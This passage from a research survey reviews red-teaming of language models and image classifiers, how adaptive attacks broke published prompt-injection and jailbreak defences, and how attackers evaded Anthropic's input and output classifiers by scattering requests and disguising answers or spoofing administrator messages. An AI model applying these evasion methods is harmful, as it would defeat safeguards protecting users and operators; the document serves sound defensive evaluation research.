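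One such attack contains realistic content, imitation reasoning, an appeal to an invented policy, and an instruction. It could be a compound strategy, but Wallace and colleagues do not report what happens when a part is removed. GPT-Red can also write programs that combine several attack strategies, which makes combinations easy to try. No figures show how often these combinations succeed where their components fail.

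Wallace and colleagues think imitating private reasoning was a new strategy when they found it, but add that other researchers discovered it independently. It is therefore better evidence that a trained attacker can find new strategies than that it finds strategies people would miss.

They also observed the collapse that Liu and colleagues describe. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when the defender was learning too. An attacker trained against nine different frozen defenders learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and its attacks on one did not always work on the others. Training against a single defender that keeps learning may therefore not be enough to keep the attacks varied.

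GPT-Red found more successful attacks than people had in scenarios from a public competition. That comparison doesn't measure novelty, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. GPT-Red also manipulated a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It used a very old trick to change a price, sending a message with false details that made it seem to come from an administrator.

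Some successes in training were not real attacks. In one task, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols. An attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

### Testing the finished defender

Liu and colleagues tested their finished models against three attack methods that adapt to the defender. X-Teaming is the closest of the three to a compound strategy, because it splits a harmful request into questions that look harmless and asks them over several turns. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 76% of 50 harmful behaviours before training to 66% afterwards, a difference of only five behaviours. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises a single prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Self-RedTeam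 trained on single requests, which may be why it helped less against a sequence of them.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate private reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

The results were weaker on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had held out of training. On these, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though grading errors may account for some of the failures. It resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, but those dated from 2025, before the model existed.

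GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so this was a harder test than a static evaluation. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, a version of KataGo that had learned to withstand the previous ring attacker still lost most of its games to a newly trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against GPT-5.6, nor do Liu and colleagues report training one against their finished defenders. Training a new attacker for Self-RedTeam would take little compute, since a full training run takes about two to four hours on four processors.

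## What happened when published defences were attacked anew

Researchers have designed new attacks against many other published defences that their designers reported to be effective. They study how each defence works and look for an attack suited to it.

### Two studies of image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of them hid the gradient from attackers by using a step that has no gradient, making random choices, or running such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the level the designers had claimed.

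One of the broken defences resized every picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack covering many more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

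Another group of designers had proposed five ways of altering a picture before classifying it. One rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean pictures, a step that has no gradient and involves random choices, so the attackers had to approximate the gradient and average it over those choices. Accuracy under the strongest of the five alterations fell from more than 60% to zero. The attackers combined two methods of searching for an attack, but the result was still a single change to the picture. Athalye and colleagues do not report how well either method works alone against this defence, so the size of any interaction effect is unknown.

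By 2020 the designers of nearly all new image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than a classifier without the defence.

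The designers' own tests had failed for several reasons. Many designers reused an adaptive attack that had broken some earlier defence, without refitting it to their own. Others had their attack maximise a score that did not track success, so even a perfect search would have missed the weakness. Some repeated the pixel-recoding defence's mistake of using a weak attack for adversarial training.

The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and needed only well-known tools. Some defences had many parts, but the attackers often had to target only one or two of those parts. The study is therefore strong evidence that a defence can pass its designers' tests and still be weak.

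All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked failed, but this doesn't show how often published defences fail in general, because they chose each defence to illustrate a distinct idea. They did choose the defences before knowing the results, and they reported every case. For twelve of the defences, the designers accepted that the attacks worked. For the other, the designers did not reply.

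No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For language models, this conclusion now looks too strong.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models, using general methods that adapt through feedback. The defences fall into four groups:

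| Group | How the defence works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds instructions or markers to the prompt, or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
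| Secret knowledge | runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

There were also four kinds of attacker. A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The researchers consider such attacks unreliable for text and used one only against RPO. They used the reinforcement-learning attacker described earlier against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. This attacker had 32 sessions of five tries each for every test case, and it received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

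The third attacker was an evolutionary search that kept a collection of attack texts. At each step, a language model read some of these texts and their results and wrote eight new ones, and another model scored how close each new text came to success. The search kept the best text for each combination of length and novelty, much as the Core War experiment kept the best program of each type. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case. The fourth attacker was a crowd of people in a public competition.

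Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and on 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded on 96% of them against RPO. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. For Data Sentinel, they instead measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's. Accuracy was above 80%, about the same as with no defence.

MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent with tools such as email and calendars reads text planted by an attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against the model in 96% of cases. The model withstood known attacks but not new ones, as did KataGo after its developer trained it on known attacks.

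The search produced the following results on AgentDojo for the seven defences that can be added to any model. Each rate is out of 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, or fewer pairings for Protect AI. The static attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
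| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence. A developer who tested any of the seven defences on that model with the static attack alone would have measured perfect protection and might have credited the defence. Spotlighting's lowest success rate for the static attack, 1%, has the same problem, because it was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted that attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed the static attack's success rate.

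Some of the defences may still have helped. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting made no difference on Gemini but seems to have made GPT-5 Mini harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would also overcome GPT-5 Mini, and they warn that results vary a lot between runs of the search, which ran only once per case. PIGuard also reduced the share of users' ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, from 74% to 39%.

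### Which attacks worked

Many of the successful attacks were simple. Some presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Others imitated instructions from the system's operator, or redefined the user's task so that the attacker's task seemed to be part of it. The attack texts that got past the filters often looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked much harmless text.

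Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the texts their search produced, and in most cases there is no evidence that the attacks had to combine strategies.

However, they describe the lack of new strategies as an impression "at a glance" and did not sort the attacks systematically. The search also included encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and disguises, and some successful texts may have needed several of these at once.

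The clearest compound strategy in the study is an attack on MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, because the action probably came from planted text.

The researchers first ran their search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without giving it information about how the defence works. The search succeeded in 76% of cases because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action in the normal run but not in MELON's second run. When given full knowledge of MELON, the search quickly found an attack that succeeded in 95% of cases. This attack combined the planted instruction with text that kept the second run from exposing it.

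The second part is harmless alone, and MELON is designed to catch the first. Against MELON on the same model, the benchmark's fixed instruction succeeded in 23% of cases and the two-part attack in 95%. That gap also includes the benefit of better wording. The uninformed search, which optimised its wording too, reached 76%. Some of the remaining 19 points may come from knowing how the defence works. Rerunning the finished attacks without the second part would better measure its contribution.

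### People compared with the automated search

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an AI agent to read and could watch its reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Participants eventually beat all 40 challenges.

In 29 scenarios, human competitors and the automated search attacked the same defence and model. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the crowd, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd's advantage may therefore come largely from its many independent attempts.

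The results look very different as a share of submissions. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON therefore made each attempt much less likely to work, though people still found 69 successful attacks across all the models they faced. However, PromptGuard appeared to help the attackers on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make attacks easier, so differences in who took part or how much practice they had probably affected these rates.

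In the competition, a successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (words or word fragments), and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to delete anything the attack did not need. If the shortest texts still contained two distinct techniques, this would be good evidence that both were necessary. Nasr and colleagues do not report such an analysis. The scoring may also have discouraged people from trying long combinations.

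### How much help the attackers had

Real attackers would usually have less information than the search, which received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Someone who plants text in a stranger's email normally sees neither, and may never learn how the agent responded. But attackers can practise on their own copy of a filter or model when it is available to the public.

Nasr and colleagues did not limit computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results suggest that breaking one often takes little effort. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and model. These medians exclude the cases in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the typical effort against the stronger combinations. Each query also involved calls to capable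 language models, and a poorly funded attacker might not be able to afford many of them.

The success rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the tests differed. The researchers used each defence's original benchmark where they could, and chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against it. A 98% rate for producing harmful answers, for example, is not comparable to a 71% rate for misdirecting an agent.

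The study also left out a family of defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, planted text could not change such a plan, so the attack was certain to fail. These defences suit fewer tasks, but leaving them out means the study does not show that every kind of defence fails.

In the StruQ experiments, the attacker had to make the model produce a certain phrase. During training, the attacker learned to raise its automated score by repeating the phrase many times, which gave no meaningful evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring this way.

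### Newer models and fixed templates

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests attacks on three later ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), uses 7,826 harmful requests and compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones. It was not designed to re-test a published success rate.

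In the adaptive attack, called tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, tests them on the target, and develops the most promising ones through up to three levels. In another attack, a model rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, without feedback. The fixed attacks are six templates that disguise a request, for example by encoding it or setting up a role-play.

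| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 7,826 requests |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 7,826 requests |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested | 46,956 attempts |

There were exactly six times as many template attempts as requests, so Franco seems to have applied each of the six templates once to each request, without combining them, although Franco does not say so outright. Someone could test the combinations, because the templates come from h4rm3l, a toolkit its designers describe as a language for composing attacks. The low success rates show that the six templates rarely work alone against these models, but provide no evidence about how well two of them work together.

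The success rates also have different denominators. Tree search may send many prompts for one request, but the whole search counts as a single attempt. If the 80 successful template attempts against Opus 4.8 all involved different requests, the six templates together succeeded on 1.0% of requests, and tree search's success rate was still more than eight times as high.

Learning from the target's responses may explain only part of this gap. About half of the tree search's successes against each Fable model came at the first of its three levels. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewrite with no feedback did nearly as well as the full search. Much of the advantage over templates may therefore come from using a model to write a new prompt for each request. Testing with a fixed list of templates misses this kind of attack, even when the attacker never adapts.

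These attackers used open-weight models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, which Franco ran on local processors, and they saw only the text that the targets returned. The objection that only well-funded attackers could achieve such results is therefore weaker here than for the study of twelve defences.

The automated judging is a larger concern. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the responses it reviewed, and the most lenient 66.5%. If all five had to agree, the combined success rate for tree search and persuasive rewriting would fall from 5.8% to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, from 2.7% to 0.8% for Fable 5 and from 8.2% to 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. The study could also have missed some successes, because the judges reviewed only responses that an earlier automatic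 scorer had flagged.

Comparing the three models is less reliable. Franco tested Fable 5.1 later, with a different attacker model and a different scorer guiding the tree search. Fable 5 also returned text for only 56% of the attempts in the first two rows of the table, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that received an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Its lower overall success rate against Fable 5 therefore comes mainly from that model answering less often.

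### Anthropic's classifiers and their redesign

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack one of its defences, so readers can follow that defence from its first test through a redesign. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's output as the model produces it. If either finds harmful content, the system blocks the exchange.

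Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. To add variety, the developers translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, singly and in combination.

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to each of ten forbidden questions, and offered a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. At a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got answers to more than six.

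An apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from an error in how Anthropic had connected the system's parts. The system could keep sending text for a short time after the output classifier had flagged it. The classifiers had worked as intended, and testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

Willison (2025), a software developer, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Participants did extract some harmful information. Sharma and colleagues argue that a universal jailbreak matters most because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. That is a reasonable priority for complex weapons, but a model can still give harmful answers even if no universal jailbreak exists.

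The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in ordinary use. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

According to The Decoder (2025), Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Of 339 active participants, four passed all eight levels, and Anthropic concluded that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers and role-play. The 95% figure was fair for the attempts in the test set, but it did not predict whether determined people could bypass the defence.

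### Did combined techniques prompt the redesign?

Combined techniques were part of the reason. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design, and some attackers exploited both. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by spreading pieces of it through harmless material. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which was not given the request, would not recognise it.

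Such an attack is a compound strategy because it combines hiding the request from the input classifier with disguising the answer from the output classifier. An attacker who uses only one of these techniques can still be blocked by the other classifier. Cunningham and colleagues do not report success rates for each technique alone, so the size of the interaction effect is unknown. Hiding the request may have been enough in some cases, since they say attackers disguised the answer only when necessary.

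Combining the techniques also made the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that both scattered the request and disguised the answer, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers and still receive wrong instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better combination could preserve more of the model's ability.

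Anthropic responded by replacing the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This removes the gap between the checks instead of adding the new attacks to a list of known ones. Later versions screen exchanges with a first check that takes less compute, and send only the suspicious ones to this classifier. In the final version, the first check reads the protected model's internal activity.

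The table gives the results of Anthropic's paid tests. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection, since it counts attacks that are not universal.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
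| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rate fell with the redesign, but the counts are small. If the final version had been exactly as vulnerable as the original, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming that discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been

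$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 12\%.$$

An improvement is still the more likely explanation, especially since the change addresses a known weakness. But the rates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests, and the final version protected a different model.

A rate per attempt is also a limited measure of safety against universal jailbreaks. It reflects how hard they are to find, but an attacker who finds one can reuse or share it. Participants found four against the original design, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the combined classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final version in about 1,700 hours.

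They also found none against the two-stage version, but experts working outside the paid programme did. It took them substantial effort and automated tools.

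## Testing and building defences without relying on a list of known attacks

When testers find no universal jailbreak, as with Anthropic's final classifier, how much that proves depends on how they chose their attacks. Developers can also test combinations of attacks systematically, hold some kinds of attack out of training, or build a defence that provably stops a whole class of attacks.

### What a clean test proves

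Suppose a tester draws attacks at random from a large collection, and each draw succeeds with probability $p$. All of $n$ independent draws fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failed attempts, the limit is about 0.3%.

The draws must be independent, as in Kaur's calculation. If a tester applies ten templates to 100 requests each, and each template works on every request or on none, the 1,000 attempts count as only ten draws and the limit is 26%.

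The limit also applies only to the average over the collection, whereas an attacker looks for the best attack in it. If one attack in 10,000 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 0.01%. A test of 1,000 random draws will miss the working attack about 90% of the time, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

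In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 949 test cases for AI agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defence. This gives a statistical upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. They warn that the result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since large-scale adaptive testing has succeeded against every frontier model it covered.

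### Covering combinations systematically

Software engineers also have more combinations of settings than they can test. Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) states. Engineers therefore use a *covering array*, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for every small group of factors.

Three on-off switches have eight possible settings. Four tests cover every setting of every pair, one with all three switches off and one for each way of having two on and one off. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. They form 120 groups of three, each with eight settings, so there are 960 three-way settings to cover. Each test covers 120 of these, one from each group, and 13 well-chosen tests cover them all.

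Those 13 tests will reveal any failure that depends on three switches or fewer, provided it occurs whenever those switches have the wrong settings. They can miss a failure that depends on four, because four switches have 16 combinations of settings and 13 tests cannot include them all.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well covering arrays find failures in models that answer questions about pictures. They changed the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one picture change with one question change. In one case, the model still answered correctly after either a slight blur or a few misread letters alone, but the two together changed its answer from "Black" to "Brown".

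One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but it failed 28.7% of them under at least one combination of changes. Another, Qwen3-VL, answered 658 questions correctly under the same conditions and failed 25.8% of them under at least one combination. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests, so an average over tests would have hidden how many questions were affected.

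Each question had 400 chances to fail under combinations and only 40 under single changes, so the number of tries may explain some of the gap. Some questions might also have failed under single changes if the researchers had tried 400 different ones. Random variation between runs is a minor cause, because about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, while fewer than 1% of matched passing tests turned into failures. Grading errors also matter a little. In a manual review of 71 failures, the researchers judged 57 to be valid.

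The next table gives the share of affected questions that each method found within 25 combined tests.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate factors and covered every pair of values. They did better than random testing but worse than testing the strongest changes first. Many failures depended on particular values of all four factors, and an array of 25 tests includes only one in 16 of the possible combinations. If a tester instead treats each altered picture and each altered question as a single value, covering every pair requires all 400 tests. The coverage an array guarantees therefore depends on how the tester divides the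 input into factors.

### Does this work for text and sequences?

A covering array needs a finite list of factors and values. A tester could treat ten jailbreak techniques as ten switches, but each technique has countless wordings, and the array covers only the ones the tester writes. Wan and Wang saw a small version of this problem because their stronger typing errors could fall on different letters from the weaker ones. A question could therefore pass the strongest test and fail a weaker one. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of strongest changes, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL still failed elsewhere in the collection.

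Combining several techniques in one test can also hide a dangerous pair. If a filter blocks the whole prompt because it recognises one technique, the tester never learns whether two of the others would have worked together. Smaller combinations reduce this risk but require more tests.

Another approach is to define the factors inside the model. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a method that generates inputs to cover combinations of neuron activations. This gives a finite list of factors even for open-ended inputs, but it can take a lot of computation for a large model. Wan and Wang also cite evidence that covering more neuron activations does not always reveal more faults.

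Ordinary covering arrays ignore the order of steps. A tester can cover every ordered pair of steps with only two tests, one with all the steps in some order and one in reverse. But this works only if the steps in between do not interfere, and an attack may need its second step to immediately follow the first. The "combinatorial test sequences" in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) concern the order in which engineers run separate test cases when they may not have time for all of them, not the order of steps within a test.

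### Holding attacks out of training

A developer can also estimate how a defence will handle new attacks by testing it on kinds of attack left out of its training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set aside six attacks on image classifiers for this purpose. One adds $\ell_1$ noise, another warps the picture, and others add fog or snow in patterns that the attacker adjusts to cause mistakes.

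Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each classifier with the best results of classifiers trained on the attack in question:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy under }A\text{ at strength }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy after training on }A}.$$

A score of 100 means the classifier resists the attack as well as if it had trained on that attack. Classifiers tested against the attack they had trained on could score above 80.

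Without adversarial training, the average score on the six held-out attacks was 14.0. Training on $\ell_2$ noise, which has a limit on the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, raised it to 50.7. Training on both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise took twice the computation and raised it only to 50.9, so adding a second kind of attack to the training barely improved the defence against attacks that weren't included.

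Training harder on one attack could make other attacks more effective. As Kang and colleagues increased the strength of the $\ell_\infty$ noise used in training, the score against that noise rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ noise would have missed this decline.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple picture changes and uses no attacks, raised one network's held-out average from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training on $\ell_2$ noise gave a much higher held-out average, but in a separate comparison it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by about ten points.

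These scores are evidence about attacks that resemble the six in the test. Kang and colleagues tested each attack separately, so the average does not measure resistance to combinations such as fog with warping. The test also loses its value once developers train on the six attacks. Held-out tests can still reveal weaknesses in newer systems, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6.

### A bound on the loss from unforeseen attacks

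Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when resistance to known attacks should carry over to a larger set. They call the known set $S$ and the larger set, which includes $S$, $T$. The classifier first turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$, and then chooses a label from them. The *variation* of the features is the greatest distance that an attacker can create between them, averaged over pictures:

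$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|.$$

Here $T(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may use. Dai and colleagues prove that

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average losses under the worst attacks in each set. The constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how quickly the loss can change with the classifier's output, and the output with the features. If both are 1 and the variation is 0.2, the larger set can increase the loss by at most 0.2.

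The developer cannot measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an *expansion function* $s$ such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$. Reducing the variation under known attacks, $V(h,S)$, then also lowers the upper bound on the variation under unknown attacks, $V(h,T)$.

The result depends mostly on this assumption. If $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, the variation over $S$ is zero for every classifier, so it gives no information about $T$. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for certain linear feature extractors and noise attacks, but it is unknown whether one exists for neural networks in general.

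The experiments added a penalty for variation to ordinary adversarial training. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise had 2.5% accuracy when the attacker could choose the most effective of several attacks for each picture, including stronger noise, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised this to 12.6%, which still left most attacked pictures misclassified, and reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%.

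In the theorem, $T$ can be any set of altered pictures that includes $S$, so it can contain combinations of attacks. The experiment, however, let the attacker choose only one kind of attack at a time, so it gives no direct evidence about pictures that are both warped and recoloured. Dai and colleagues also caution that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

### Making the search for attacks more reliable

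When no theorem applies, the main evidence for a defence is that capable people tried to break it and failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a checklist that helps show whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attack was badly run. The paper allows a defence to depend on a secret only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

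Several checks can show that an attack is not working properly. Allowing larger changes to the input should increase the attack's success rate until the model's accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. Attacks that use the gradient should usually beat attacks that do not. If they do worse, the defence is probably hiding the gradient, like the broken defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

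The checklist also asks for success rates to be combined picture by picture. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier is right about picture $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. The recommended measure is the first of these two:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}f(a(x))\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}f(a(x)).$$

If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the pictures, its accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but 0% when a picture counts as correct only if the classifier withstands both. The 0% figure is the right one for an attacker who can try both. It still covers only listed attacks, so a tester who wants to include combinations has to add them to the list as separate attacks.

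The checklist's designers say that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested support this caution, since many of their designers had tried adaptive attacks and still missed the weakness.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives image classifiers a guarantee that does not depend on finding the best attack. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

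Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let the most common label appear with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture whose $\ell_2$ length is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. With two labels, a change of length $d$ leaves the winning label with a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which is above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

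For example, let pixel values run from 0 to 1, with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the radius $R$ is about 0.64.

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. The rule for clean tests applies here because the defender, not the attacker, draws the noise, so the independence assumption holds. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, $p_A$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37.

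The guarantee covers every combination of changes with a total length below $R$, including combinations nobody has thought of. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so brightening each by 0.01 is a change of length $0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.55$, which is inside the radius of 0.64. Brightening each by 0.02 is a change of length 1.11, which is outside the radius, although a person would hardly notice it.

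Two changes can therefore be covered separately but not together. Brightening by 0.01 and adding noise of length 0.5 are each within the radius, but their combined length can reach 1.05.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also points out that proofs of robustness generally apply only to specific pictures. With smoothing, the defender has to calculate a radius for each new picture, which may be too small to be useful. In 2019, the estimated robustness of the best defences without proofs was often orders of magnitude greater than any robustness researchers could prove.

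### Limiting what planted text can do

No comparable measure of distance captures what a sentence can make a language model do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead restricts what an AI agent can do after reading untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a simple example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

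1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the chat, writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, and send him the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs the address, a second model reads the chat and extracts it. This model cannot use any tools.
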